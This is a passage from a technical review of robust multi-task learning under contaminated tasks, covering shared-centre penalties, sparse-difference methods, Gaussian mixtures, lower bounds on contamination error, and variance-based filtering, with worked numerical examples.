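Single-task prediction does not have this problem. Least squares projects the n responses onto a space of at most d dimensions. The error in the fitted values is the projection of the noise, which has an expected squared length of at most d, so the mean squared prediction error is at most d/n whatever the eigenvalues are. On the sphere, squared prediction error is about 1/d times squared parameter error. ARMUL's safety bound of (1/ρ²)d/n therefore becomes a prediction bound of d × d/n, which for d = 100 is 100 times what the task achieves alone. The sphere is a mild case, since multiplying every covariate by √d would restore ρ to about 1. Multiplying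 all covariates by the same factor does not help when some directions vary much less than others.

The problem affects the method as well as the proof. Suppose a task has two uncorrelated covariates with mean squares of 1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.15. ARMUL moves the task's estimate to the centre if the slope of the task's loss there is at most λ. If the task's own estimate differs from the centre by 10 in the second coefficient only, the slope is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so ARMUL moves the estimate to the centre. If that difference is real, the prediction error is then √0.01 × 10 = 1.0. With 100 samples and unit noise, fitting the task alone would give a prediction error of about √(2/100) = 0.14.

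Kim's estimator changes the norm in the penalty. It minimises

Σ_j [ f_j(θ_j) + λ‖θ_j − β‖_Σj ], where ‖v‖_Σj = √(vᵀΣ_j v)

and f_j is half the mean squared residual. The new norm is the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of θ_j and β on the task's own covariates. In the two-covariate example this distance is 1.0, well above λ, so the estimate moves only 0.15 towards the centre.

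In this norm, the squared loss has a curvature of exactly one in every direction that the covariates span. As for ARMUL, balancing the slopes of the loss and the penalty shows that each estimate stays within a fixed distance of the single-task estimate, but that distance is now λ, not divided by ρ. Kim sets λ to a constant times √(dζ/n), where ζ = log(16m/κ) and κ is the allowed probability of failure. Every task that follows a linear model, outlier or not, then has a squared prediction error of order dζ/n. This safety guarantee holds even if Σ_j is singular, so it covers a regression with 100 samples and 100 parameters, which ARMUL's theorem excludes. But the logarithm now multiplies d instead of being added to it, and with 400 tasks and κ = 0.05, ζ is about 12. In practice, Kim recommends a λ proportional to √(d/n) and suggests choosing the multiplier by cross-validation.

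To gain from sharing, the tasks need covariates that vary in similar directions. Kim measures this with a balancedness constant B, the smallest number for which

vᵀΣ_j v ≤ B · vᵀΣ_S v for every direction v and every task j,

where Σ_S is the average second-moment matrix of the clean tasks. If all tasks have the same matrix, B is 1, however uneven that matrix is. If each clean task's covariates vary only in directions that the others lack, B is about the number of clean tasks and there is nothing useful to share. When B is at most of order min(1/ε, m), a clean task has a squared prediction error of order

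ζ [ Bd/(mn) + min(Bδ², d/n) + B²ε²d/n ].

With B = 1, this bound depends on δ and ε in the same way as ARMUL's. Differences in the covariates make bad tasks more damaging. In the running example with δ = 0, the bracket is 0.0025 + 0.01 when B = 1, which gives a prediction error of 0.11. The error rises to 0.41 with B = 4, and with B = 10 the contamination term alone equals the single-task error.

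These bounds apply to predictions at the training covariates. They carry over to new samples when Σ_j is close to its expected value, which for Gaussian-like covariates requires somewhat more than d samples. Otherwise, Kim needs a known limit on parameter size to prove safety.

Kim's simulations used 30 tasks, each with 100 samples and 30 covariates, and in most of them the scale of the covariates fell steeply from the first to the last. With 10% outlier tasks and δ between 0.2 and 3.2, the new method had a mean squared prediction error of 0.014 to 0.026 over all tasks, while pooling, single-task learning and ARMUL all stayed above 0.041. Raising the outlier fraction ε from 0.05 to 0.4 raised the new method's error smoothly from 0.006 to 0.046. In a harder test, half the tasks were outliers and B ranged from 5 to 20. The new method was best at B = 5, but single-task learning was best at larger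 values, with the new method close behind. The theorem guarantees only safety in this test, because B always exceeds 1/ε = 2.

Kim also tested the new method on the smartphone recordings of 30 volunteers, this time to distinguish standing from other activities using all 561 variables. It misclassified 1.25% of the test samples, compared with 4.67% for single-task learning, 5.24% for ARMUL and 7.61% for pooling. ARMUL becomes single-task learning as λ approaches zero, so it may have done worse than single-task learning because the search didn't include small enough values of λ.

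The theory does not explain this large improvement. Kim estimates B at about 30 for these data and calls this "far from a completely degenerate transfer geometry". But the estimate can never exceed 30, because it compares each task's matrix with an average over all 30 tasks, which includes a thirtieth of that matrix. When B is 30, the first term of the bound, Bd/(mn), equals the single-task rate. Kim concludes that balancedness is mainly a sufficient condition for gains, which seems right.

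### Tasks that differ in a few coefficients

A single coefficient can make the Euclidean distance between two tasks large. If 99 of 100 coefficients agree and the last differs by 10, the distance is 10 and ARMUL's bound gives no gain. Xu and Bastani (2021), in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*, instead assume that each θ_j* equals a shared vector plus a correction with at most s nonzero coordinates of any size.

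Diabetes records from 13 hospitals support the assumption that differences are sparse. At each hospital, at most 8 of the 77 coefficients differed significantly from the shared model. This may overstate the sparsity, since a difference can be real without being statistically significant, especially at a hospital with few patients.

Their method first fits least squares to each task separately. For each coefficient, it sorts the m estimates, discards a fixed fraction at each end and averages the rest. This trimmed mean gives a centre β̂. Each task then returns to its own data and minimises

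(1/n)‖Y_j − X_jθ‖² + λ_j Σ_k |θ_k − β̂_k|,

where X_j and Y_j hold the task's covariates and responses. This is a LASSO regression on the differences from the centre. The penalty sets most of them to exactly zero and leaves a few large ones.

With an ordinary average, the second step could have to correct every coordinate in every task. When m = 400 and s = 5, the tasks have up to 2,000 unusual coefficients between them, enough to shift the average in all 100 coordinates. Trimming removes the unusual values in any coordinate where only a small fraction of tasks differ. It can fail where at least a fraction ζ of the tasks differ, but there are at most ms/(ζm) = s/ζ such coordinates. For s = 5 and ζ = 0.2, that is at most 25 of the 100, and the LASSO step can correct them.

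The choice of ζ involves a trade-off. The LASSO step has to correct about s/ζ coordinates, each with an error of about 1/√n. In the other coordinates, the unusual values that survive trimming can shift the centre by about ζ/√n each, for a total of dζ/√n. The two are equal at ζ = √(s/d), and the sum of absolute errors over all coefficients is then of order

√(sd/n) + d/√(mn),

up to logarithms, compared with d/√n for single-task learning. With 1,000 samples per task, d = 100, s = 5 and m = 400, this is 0.87 against 3.2. At s = d the bound returns to the single-task rate.

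A task with very little data gains more. If the other tasks each have about d² times as many samples, the centre is estimated almost exactly and most of the error comes from the sparse correction. The error is then of order s/√n_j, up to a factor logarithmic in d. This requires an extreme imbalance, since with d = 100 the other tasks each need about 10,000 times as much data.

In *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2023) improve the first rate by replacing the trimmed mean with a weighted median and the LASSO with a separate test for each coefficient. If a task's estimate of a coefficient is within a few standard errors of the median, they replace it with the median, and otherwise they leave it unchanged. For tasks of similar size, this improves the rate by a factor of √(d/s), which reduces the first term to s/√n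 and the total in the example from 0.87 to 0.32. They also prove a matching lower bound. Both methods rely on separate least-squares fits, so they need more samples than parameters in most tasks, and both proofs need the eigenvalue condition that Kim avoids.

Both theorems also assume that every task fits the sparse pattern. Xu and Bastani's counting argument still allows for contaminated tasks. Each one adds a bad value to every coordinate, and trimming can tolerate this if ζ is sufficiently above ε. But then ζ cannot shrink to √(s/d) when √(s/d) is smaller than ε, and the contamination adds an error of order εd/√n.

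Xu and Bastani also apply their estimator to sequential decisions. In a contextual bandit, a patient with known features arrives at one of m hospitals, which chooses one of K treatments and observes only that treatment's result. Regret is the total expected benefit lost compared with always choosing the best treatment. The algorithm first tries all the treatments in rotation, then works in batches that double in length and refits the models only between batches. Refitting after every patient would make the hospitals' estimates depend on one another, but the analysis of the trimmed mean requires them to be independent.

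After T patients, a hospital's regret is of order Kd(s + d/m), up to logarithms, compared with d² in earlier work on a single hospital. For d = 100, s = 5 and m = 400, and ignoring K, that is 525 instead of 10,000, although the new bound has an extra factor of log T. The analysis assumes that any treatment that is best for some patients at one hospital is also best for some patients at a fixed fraction of the others. Otherwise the other hospitals would rarely use it and would have little data on it to share.

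In the diabetes records, the two-step estimator improved on separate least squares by 3.7% at a hospital with 301 patients and by 8% at one with 246. In a sequential version, where the algorithm decided whether to intervene, its accuracy became statistically indistinguishable from that of the best linear rule in hindsight after about 150 patients at one hospital and about 75 at another. Pooling did well at the very start, when there was too little data to learn how the hospitals differed.

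### Gaussian mixtures and matching clusters

A hospital may want to divide its patients into two groups without any diagnoses to learn from. *Unsupervised Multi-task and Transfer Learning on Gaussian Mixture Models* (Tian, Weng and Feng, 2022) studies this problem for many tasks at once. In a clean task, each sample comes from cluster 2 with probability w and from cluster 1 otherwise. The clusters are Gaussian with means μ₁ and μ₂, and they share a covariance matrix Σ. The best rule for assigning a new sample to a cluster uses w, the two means and the discriminant vector b = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). Across clean tasks, each of these four quantities lies near a common centre, but the covariance matrices need not be similar. The remaining tasks can contain any data.

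The usual way to fit a single mixture is expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting from a rough guess, EM computes the probability that each sample belongs to each cluster, re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. The multi-task version adds a shared-centre penalty to the re-estimation step, with separate centres for w, μ₁, μ₂ and b. The penalty level starts high because the errors in early estimates exceed sampling noise, then decreases towards √((d + log m)/n) over the iterations.

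Cluster labels create a difficulty that regression does not have. Exchanging μ₁ with μ₂ and w with 1 − w leaves the distribution unchanged, so one task's cluster 1 may be another's cluster 2, and the penalty would then pull the wrong means together. Tian and colleagues score a labelling by summing the distance between first means and the distance between second means over all pairs of tasks. If three one-dimensional tasks start with the mean pairs (0, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), the score is 16. Swapping the third task's labels reduces it to 0.

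Checking every labelling of m tasks takes 2^m evaluations, which is infeasible for 400 tasks. A greedy alternative goes through the tasks once and swaps each task's labels if that lowers the score. Bad tasks have limited influence on either method because swapping a clean task's labels changes its distance to any other point by at most the distance between its own two means, no matter how far away that point is.

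The proof for the greedy method requires the initial labels to agree in a clear majority of clean tasks. With 40 bad tasks and 360 clean ones, fewer than 160 of the clean tasks must have the minority labelling. If each task's labelling were decided by a coin toss, this condition would hold only about 3% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a single pass worked well in the simulations. Tian and colleagues suggest running the method from many random labellings and keeping the most frequent result.

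With correctly matched labels and enough rounds, the error in a clean task's w, means and discriminant vector is of order

√(d/(mn)) + ε√((d + log m)/n) + min(h, √((d + log m)/n)),

where h is the largest distance of any of these quantities from its centre. This is the same form as ARMUL's bound. The covariance matrices keep the single-task rate because the method does not share them. The probability of assigning a new patient to the wrong cluster exceeds the best possible by at most the order of the squared error. With n = 10,000, d = 100, m = 400, ε = 0.1 and h = 0, the parameter error is 0.015, compared with 0.1 for single-task learning. The excess probability is then about 0.0002 instead of 0.01, with constants and logarithms dropped.

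The theorem requires n to be a large multiple of d + log m, the clusters to be well separated, and the starting estimates for every clean task to be fairly close to the truth. Sharing can therefore refine roughly correct clusterings, but it is not guaranteed to help a task whose own data gave a poor starting estimate. When d is large, the contamination term exceeds the proved lower bound by a factor of about √d, and Tian and colleagues suspect that the upper bound is the loose one.

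### Treatment effects and confidence intervals

Sometimes the goal is to estimate one number for each hospital, such as the effect of a treatment, when other influences on the outcome follow an unknown function that differs between hospitals. Bhattacharya, Chen and Liang (2025) study such models in *Late Fusion Multi-task Learning for Semiparametric Inference with Nuisance Parameters*. In a simple case, the outcome is Y = θ_jT + f_j(X) + noise, where T is the treatment, θ_j is its effect at hospital j, and X is the patient's other features. Each hospital uses a flexible method to predict Y from X and T from X, then regresses the unexplained part of Y on the unexplained part of T. Small errors in the two predictions have only a second-order effect on the estimate of θ_j, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

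The hospitals send their estimates and variances to a central server, which combines them with a shared-centre penalty. If the two prediction errors are n^(−a) and n^(−b), a clean task's error is of order

1/√(mn) + n^(−(a+b)) + min(δ, λ) + ελ,

with λ about √(log m/n). Adding tasks does not reduce the second term. With n = 1,000 and a = b = 0.3, that term is 0.016, compared with 0.032 for a hospital alone and 0.0016 for ideal pooling of 400 hospitals. Sharing therefore roughly halves the error at best, unless the unknown functions are also similar and the hospitals share those too. In two mammography trials split into four tasks, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that combining the effect estimates alone gave about the same prediction error as separate learning. The improvement came from sharing the functions as well.

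Their theorems give rates of convergence, but a valid confidence interval also requires the error's distribution and a bias much smaller than the standard error. With 400 tasks, the pooled standard error is 0.05/√n, while bad tasks with ε = 0.1 can add a bias of about 0.1/√n. A nominal 95% interval based on the pooled standard error could then contain the true value only about half the time.

Chen and Mukherjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Inference in Semi-parametric Heterogeneous Clustered Multitask Learning*, prove that a related estimator has an approximately Gaussian error. They require an orthogonal loss, separate samples for fitting the unknown functions and the effects, and errors in those functions that shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The hospitals must also fall into well-separated clusters with nearly equal effects within each cluster. The method then recovers the clusters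 with high probability, and its estimates behave as if the clusters had been known. The separation is essential because if two hospitals' effects differ by only about one standard error, the data cannot reliably show whether to merge them, and merging them would bias both intervals.

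## Why penalties and outlier detection lose accuracy in high dimension

The error bounds for ARMUL, for Kim's regression estimator and for the Gaussian-mixture method all contain a contamination term of order ε√(d/n). In an early version of their paper, Duan and Wang also proved a lower bound. When up to εm tasks are contaminated, no method can guarantee a clean-task error below the order of

√(d/(mn)) + min(δ, √(d/n)) + ε/√n.

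The lower bound matches ARMUL's bound except in the last term, which is smaller by a factor of √d. In the running example, this contamination term is 0.1 for ARMUL and 0.01 in the lower bound. If the 360 clean tasks agree perfectly, the total is 0.15 for ARMUL and 0.06 for the lower bound, compared with 1.0 for single-task learning.

The paper's published version instead gives a lower bound on the mean squared error over all tasks, which hides the gap because it includes the bad tasks' own errors.

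The gap could mean that the proof for ARMUL is too pessimistic, that the lower bound is too low, or that the method itself is at fault. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian and colleagues show that for Gaussian means the method is at fault, and that changing the penalty does not help. They prove a negative theorem for each of four classes of method:

| Class of method | Proved error, up to constants | Needs bad tasks? | Main conditions |
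|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the distance from one centre | ε√(d/n) | Yes | ε at most 1/4; m at least of order d/ε² and at most exponential in d |
| Penalty on the whole parameter matrix | √(d/n) | No | A fixed share of the parameters is not close to zero |
| Shared part plus task-specific part | √(d/n) | No | The same |
| Scoring tasks and discarding the worst | ε√(d/n) | Yes | d at least m, and d in the hundreds |

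### Ordinary distances in a common direction

In the running example, the sample mean of a clean task has an error of about 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates, so it lies about 1.0 from the truth. This distance varies little, and practically all 360 clean sample means lie between 0.8 and 1.2 from the truth. But the errors point in random directions, so along any fixed direction u, a clean sample mean is typically off by only 0.1.

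Suppose an adversary gives each of the 40 bad tasks a sample mean 1.0 from the truth in the direction u. These tasks look ordinary by distance. Each bad sample mean is also about 1.41 from a typical clean one, which is the usual distance between two clean sample means. But when a method averages all 400 sample means, the clean errors mostly cancel while the bad ones add up, shifting the average by 40 × 1.0/400 = 0.1. In general, the shift is ε√(d/n).

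Anyone comparing the bad tasks would notice forty identical sample means, but the adversary can avoid this by drawing each bad dataset from a Gaussian whose true mean is displaced by 0.5 along u. Each bad sample mean then lies about √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12 from the centre of the clean tasks, which is still within the normal range for clean tasks. The average shifts by 0.05, five times the contamination term in the lower bound. Forty hospitals that serve the same unusual population could cause the same shift without any adversary.

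If the direction u were known, the problem would be easy. Along u the clean sample means spread by only 0.1, so the median of the 400 projections would move by about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is ε/√n. But u could be any direction, and taking the median of each coordinate separately does not avoid the problem. If u has a component of 0.1 in each of the 100 coordinates, the bad tasks are only one standard deviation off in each. They shift each median by about 0.01, and over 100 coordinates these shifts combine into an error of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

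### Penalties around a centre

The theorem for shared-centre methods covers every estimator that minimises

Σ_j [ f_j(θ_j) + p(‖θ_j − β‖) ]

for a penalty function p that starts at zero, never decreases and meets some smoothness conditions. ARMUL uses p(x) = λx. The class also includes the squared penalty, other powers of the distance between 0 and 2, and several non-convex penalties that level off at large distances.

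As with ARMUL, solving for the task estimates first leaves a problem involving only the centre, and each penalty becomes a loss function on the sample means. Estimating the centre of m points in d dimensions when some of them are bad is a standard problem in robust statistics.

Lowering λ limits the pull of each bad task, but it also weakens the clean tasks' hold on the centre. A clean sample mean further than λ from the centre pulls on it with a constant force of λ. If the centre moves sideways by a small distance s, the direction of this pull turns by an angle of about s/1.0, so the force pulling the centre back is only about λs. The table shows the balance in the running example when the bad tasks all pull with the maximum force λ in the same direction.

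| λ | Pull of each bad task | Pull back from each clean task, per unit of shift | Shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

For small λ the two effects cancel, and the shift is 40/360 times the typical distance of a clean sample mean from the truth. That distance is √(d/n), so the shift grows with the dimension d. As λ approaches zero, the centre approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample means. Methods that combine tasks with that median therefore lose accuracy in the same way.

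In their proof, Tian and colleagues make this balance precise by expanding the slope of the centre's objective around the truth. The bad tasks contribute a slope of ε times their strongest possible pull, and dividing this slope by the total curvature gives a lower bound on the shift. If the cap on the pull is at least of order √(d/n), the shift is large because the curvature per task is bounded. If the cap is smaller, the curvature shrinks in proportion, so the ratio stays at ε√(d/n).

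Under a non-convex penalty, a task displaced by 10 may exert no pull on the centre, but an adversary can place the bad tasks at an ordinary distance, where they still pull. Setting the penalty to remove their pull also removes the pull of clean tasks. Hard thresholding, for instance, gives a squared loss that stays constant beyond λ. With λ = 0.4, no sample mean lies within λ of a centre near the truth, so every task adds λ²/2 = 0.08 to the objective. Moving the centre onto any one sample mean lowers the objective by 0.08. The minimiser is therefore a single task's sample mean, with an error of about 1.0, even when all 400 tasks are clean. If 40 bad tasks have identical sample means, the minimiser is their shared sample mean, however far away it is.

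The error in the centre leaves at least one clean task with an error of order ε√(d/n). Each clean task's estimate lies between its own sample mean and the centre, and the errors of these two points can cancel only if they point in nearly opposite directions. This cannot happen for every clean task at once, because the errors of the sample means point in random directions.

The theorem assumes that the clean tasks are identical, and its bound holds with probability at least 3/16 for the centre and at least 1/16 for the worst clean task. It requires m to be at least of order d/ε², which is 10,000 tasks for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, so it does not cover the running example. The detailed version, which gives explicit constants, requires at least 96d/ε² tasks and at most e^(d/64)/32. With ε = 0.1, both conditions can be met only when d is above about 1,260. For ARMUL, the proved error is only about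 ε√(d/n)/950. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but the direct calculation in the table is a better guide to its size.

### Penalties on the whole parameter matrix

Many older methods put the parameters in a matrix, with one row per parameter and one column per task, and penalise the whole matrix rather than using a centre. The group LASSO penalises the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths. This sets entire rows to zero, so it selects the same parameters for every task. Other versions sum the largest absolute value in each row instead.

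The theorem for this class applies to any penalty that never decreases when one entry moves away from zero and the others stay fixed. For Gaussian means, such a penalty can move an estimate below a positive sample mean but never above it. If an estimate exceeded its positive sample mean, lowering it to the sample mean would improve the fit without increasing the penalty, so the estimate could not have been the best one. When the true mean is also positive, the penalty can therefore reduce the error if the sample mean is too high, but if the sample mean is too low, the estimate stays there or falls further.

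Suppose all 400 tasks in the running example have a true mean of 1.0 in every coordinate. About half of the 40,000 sample means are too low, and they account for about half of the total squared noise. No penalty in this class can remove that half, so the root-mean-square error over the tasks is at least about √0.5 = 0.71, whereas pooling achieves 0.05. Adding tasks or tuning the penalty does not lower this bound.

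Tian and colleagues prove this for much smaller parameters too. They require a fixed share of the entries to have an absolute value of at least 1/√(2πn), or 0.04 when n = 100. If every entry meets this threshold, then even without contamination, at least one task has an error above √(d/n)/40 with probability at least 1/4. The bound weakens as more parameters approach zero, because shrinking towards zero is then appropriate.

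The result also depends on the choice of origin. Subtracting a good estimate of the common mean from all the data would make most entries small, and the theorem would then imply little. Xu and Bastani's two-step method does something similar by penalising differences from a trimmed mean. It falls outside this class, but because it trims each coefficient separately, its contamination error also grows with the dimension.

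### Decomposition methods from 2010 to 2012

Between 2010 and 2012, several groups tried to make matrix penalties more flexible by writing the parameter matrix as a sum of two matrices with different penalties. Each task's parameter is then θ_j = g_j + q_j, with g_j from one matrix and q_j from the other. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) classifies these as decomposition methods, which aim to capture more than one kind of relatedness at a time.

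The earliest of the three main examples is the dirty model of 2010, which Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi develop for regression in *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression* (2011). "Dirty" refers to data that fit no single structural pattern, not to contamination. Suppose ten covariates matter at every hospital, and each hospital also has two of its own. A penalty on whole rows handles the ten well but not the extra ones, and it pushes the entries within a row towards similar values. An ordinary LASSO allows any pattern but makes no use of the overlap. The dirty model uses one part with few nonzero rows for the shared covariates and another with few nonzero entries for the rest. Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi claimed that it would always do better than either penalty alone.

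Chen, Zhou and Ye proposed robust low-rank learning in 2011 to handle outlier tasks. The method uses a matrix with one column per task and splits it into two parts. One part has low rank, so its columns lie in a space of few dimensions. The other has few nonzero columns, each marking a task that does not fit the shared structure. *Efficient multi-task learning with adaptive temporal structure for progression prediction* criticises low-rank methods as too strict, because many real collections of tasks lack low-rank structure.

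Gong, Ye and Zhang introduced robust multi-task feature learning in 2012. It keeps the column part for outlier tasks but replaces the low-rank part with a group LASSO on the rows. The method is meant to select the covariates that the ordinary tasks share and identify the outlier tasks in a single step.

The theorem on decompositions covers the dirty model and robust feature learning, and gives the same bound as for a single matrix penalty, again without contamination. The proof first shows that the two parts of an estimate can be assumed not to have opposite signs. If an estimate of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1, replacing these with 2 and 0 keeps the sum and does not increase either penalty. Both penalties therefore pull the estimate towards zero, so estimates that are too low stay too low, as before.

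This does not contradict the original claims for these methods. "A Dirty Model for Multi-task Learning" compared its method with other sparse methods on sparse problems, whereas the theorem concerns parameters that are mostly nonzero. Flagging an outlier task can also be useful in itself, but removing the outliers does not pool the data from the remaining tasks. For Gaussian means, the dirty model's row penalty can make the entries within a row more alike only by shrinking the larger ones, and neither method can raise an estimate that is too low.

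The theorem does not apply to robust low-rank learning because its penalty, the trace norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), can fall when an entry grows. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) has a trace norm of about 2.24, but changing the 0 to 1 makes the rows identical and reduces the norm to 2. A low-rank penalty can therefore raise an estimate to match the other tasks.

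Simulations by Tian and colleagues are consistent with this, although they used linear regression rather than Gaussian means. Each simulation had 40 tasks, 8 of them contaminated, and each task had 50 samples and 50 parameters. The clean tasks' coefficients varied around a common vector with no zero entries. The table gives the average error over the clean tasks when their coefficients were identical and at the highest level of heterogeneity tested.

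| Method | Identical clean tasks | Most varied clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task learning | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Dirty model | 1.70 | 2.03 |
| Robust feature learning | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| Robust low-rank learning | 1.10 | 2.57 |
| ARMUL | 0.39 | 1.90 |

When the clean tasks were identical, the dirty model improved on single-task learning by only 9%, and robust feature learning by only 13%. The low-rank method did better, probably because identical tasks form a matrix of rank one. It did worse than single-task learning when the tasks varied in all directions.

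### Scoring tasks and discarding the worst

A more direct approach is to find and remove the bad tasks, then average the rest. Tian and colleagues study rules that score each task, keep every task with a score at or below some cutoff, and average the sample means of the tasks kept. Some rules use a trusted dataset and score each task by its distance from that dataset's mean. Another counts the other tasks whose losses clearly differ from a given task's, and keeps that task if they make up at most half of the others. A third divides the scores into two clusters and keeps the tasks in the lower one.

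The adversary in the proof replaces every bad dataset with a copy of the data from the clean task with the lowest score. The copies have the same score as the original, so any rule that keeps at least one clean task must keep the original and all the copies. In the running example, 41 of the 400 sample means would share an error of length 1.0, which shifts the average by about 41 × 1.0/400 = 0.10. A stricter threshold increases the shift. If the rule keeps only 200 tasks, the 41 identical ones shift the average by about 0.2.

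The rules can otherwise avoid this error only by discarding everything and returning zero, so the theorem assumes that the true mean is not too close to zero. It also requires at least as many dimensions as tasks, and for 400 tasks its remaining condition requires d to be about 450 or more. Under these conditions, the error exceeds ε√(d/n)/18 with probability at least 1/4.

This adversary has to see the clean data and know the scoring rule. The model Liu and Weng use for their lower bounds would not allow this, because its bad data are independent of the clean data. Checking for duplicates would also expose exact copies. But neither objection applies to the 40 tasks displaced by 0.5 along u, which require no knowledge of the clean samples and contain no duplicates. A distance threshold low enough to remove most of them would also remove many clean tasks.

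### When the gap matters

All four theorems concern unfavourable cases. If the 40 bad tasks pull in unrelated directions, the centre of ARMUL with λ = 1.5 shifts by only about 1.5 × √40/360 = 0.03, which is less than the pooling noise of 0.05. The shift is larger only if the bad tasks pull in a common direction.

The size of the gap also depends on the other sources of error. The clean-task errors for ε = 0.1 and n = 100, with constants dropped, are as follows.

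| Setting | Single-task learning | Shared-centre penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 100, m = 400, δ = 0 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| d = 100, m = 40,000, δ = 0 | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| d = 100, m = 400, δ = 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| d = 4, m = 400, δ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With 40,000 tasks, the shared-centre penalty's error is seven times the lower bound, because pooling noise is tiny and contamination causes most of the error. With four parameters, or with clean tasks that differ by 0.3, a better method could gain much less. In every row, the shared-centre penalty still beats single-task learning by a wide margin. These penalties therefore lose some of the benefit of sharing, but their safety guarantee still holds. Matrix penalties and the two decomposition methods can lose most of the benefit even when no task is bad.

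The results cover only Gaussian means, but a method that fails on identical tasks with Gaussian noise cannot have a better worst-case guarantee for any broader class of problems that includes this one. It may still do well on a particular regression dataset. The theorem on centres covers only a single centre, so it does not apply to the clustered or low-rank versions of ARMUL.

Other methods can avoid the loss altogether. The Tukey median, a point that is central in every direction, achieves the optimal error for Gaussian means, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in high dimension. Measuring how much the sample means spread in each direction takes less computation. When 40 bad tasks lie 1.0 from the truth along u, the variance of the 400 sample means in that direction is about 0.1, ten times what noise alone would produce.

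## Filtering task gradients to remove the loss from dimension

Bad tasks shift an average a long way only if they agree on a direction, and their agreement makes the sample means spread out more than they should along it. Suppose a fraction ε of the m sample means is bad. If the good and bad groups have means μ_g and μ_b and covariance matrices Σ_g and Σ_b, the covariance matrix of the whole set is

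(1 − ε)Σ_g + εΣ_b + ε(1 − ε)(μ_g − μ_b)(μ_g − μ_b)ᵀ.

If the group means differ by b along a direction v, the last term adds about εb² to the variance along v, and the bad tasks shift the overall mean by εb. The noise variance along v is only 1/n, while a distance check must detect the same displacement against noise of d/n.

Conversely, if no direction has a variance more than τ above what noise would produce, then εb² is at most about τ, and the shift εb is at most about √(ετ). With τ = ε/n this is ε/√n, the contamination term in the lower bound. A method therefore only has to bring the variance down to its expected level in every direction, without finding every bad task, because any that remain can cause only a small shift. The threshold τ cannot be much below ε/n, because deleting the most extreme εm tasks from a clean collection already changes the variance by about that much, up to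 a factor of log(1/ε).

### Removing one task at a time

Filtering began as a method for single datasets with scattered bad samples. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) traces the idea of removing outliers along the direction of largest variance to work on learning linear separators from maliciously corrupted data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) used this idea to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a general recipe that discards every point whose projection onto the direction of largest variance is too extreme.

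In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian and colleagues use a version that removes one point at a time, at random. The user supplies ε, a threshold τ and an estimate Σ̂ of the covariance that the points would have without contamination. The filter then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Subtract Σ̂ from the covariance matrix and find the top eigenvector v of the difference, which is the direction with the most excess variance.
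3. If the excess along v is at most τ, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto v and compute each one's squared distance from the mean along v. Among the fraction ε of points with the largest values, remove one, with probability proportional to its value.

In a two-dimensional example, eight clean points lie at (±1, ±1), (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). Their mean is (0, 0) and their covariance matrix is the identity, which is also the expected covariance. Two bad points lie at (3, 3), so ε is 0.2. Let τ be 0.5.

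The ten points have mean (0.6, 0.6), variance 2.24 along each axis, and covariance 1.44 between the axes. Their covariance matrix exceeds the identity most along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, where the excess is 2.68. Along v, each bad point has a squared distance of 11.5 from the mean, compared with 5.1 for the most extreme clean point, (−1, −1). An ε fraction of the ten points is two points, so the candidates are the two bad points, and the filter removes one of them.

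| Points left | Mean | Excess variance along v | Candidates for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.60, 0.60) | 2.68 | Both bad points |
| 9 | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.67 | The bad point (80%) or (−1, −1) (20%) |
| 8, if the bad point goes | (0, 0) | 0 | None; the filter stops |
| 8, if (−1, −1) goes | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.50 | The bad point (81%) or a clean point (19%) |

The last row shows the unlucky case. If the filter removes the bad point next, seven clean points remain, with a mean of (0.14, 0.14), and the filter stops. The final error is 0.20 instead of 0, which is still lower than the plain average's error of 0.85.

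A distance check would have caught these two points, since they lie 4.2 from the true mean and every clean point lies 1.4 from it. In the running example, a distance check misses the 40 tasks displaced by 0.5 along a common direction u, but a variance check can detect them. Noise gives a variance of 0.01 along u, and the displacement raises it to about 0.03. The filter's cutoff must be higher than 0.01 because, with only 400 points in 100 dimensions, noise alone raises the largest variance over all directions to about 0.022. So τ has to be at least about 0.012. Bad tasks could then cause an undetected shift of about 0.035, by the formula √(ετ), compared with 0.1 under a distance check.

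The filter chooses at random because an adversary could place the bad tasks just inside the most extreme clean ones, and a rule that always removed the most extreme point would then start by deleting clean tasks. Clean tasks contribute only a normal amount of variance along v, so when the excess is above a suitable threshold, most of the weight in step 4 must lie on bad tasks. Tian and colleagues prove that each removal then takes out a bad task with probability at least 2/3. The filter therefore stops after about 1.5εm removals, plus a margin for chance, and at worst loses roughly one clean task for every two bad ones.

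Their proof requires ε to be below 1/42, which allows nine bad tasks out of 400, far fewer than the 40 in the running example. This limit seems to come from loose inequalities in the proof rather than from the method itself, which still performed well in simulations with a quarter of the tasks contaminated.

### From sample means to gradients

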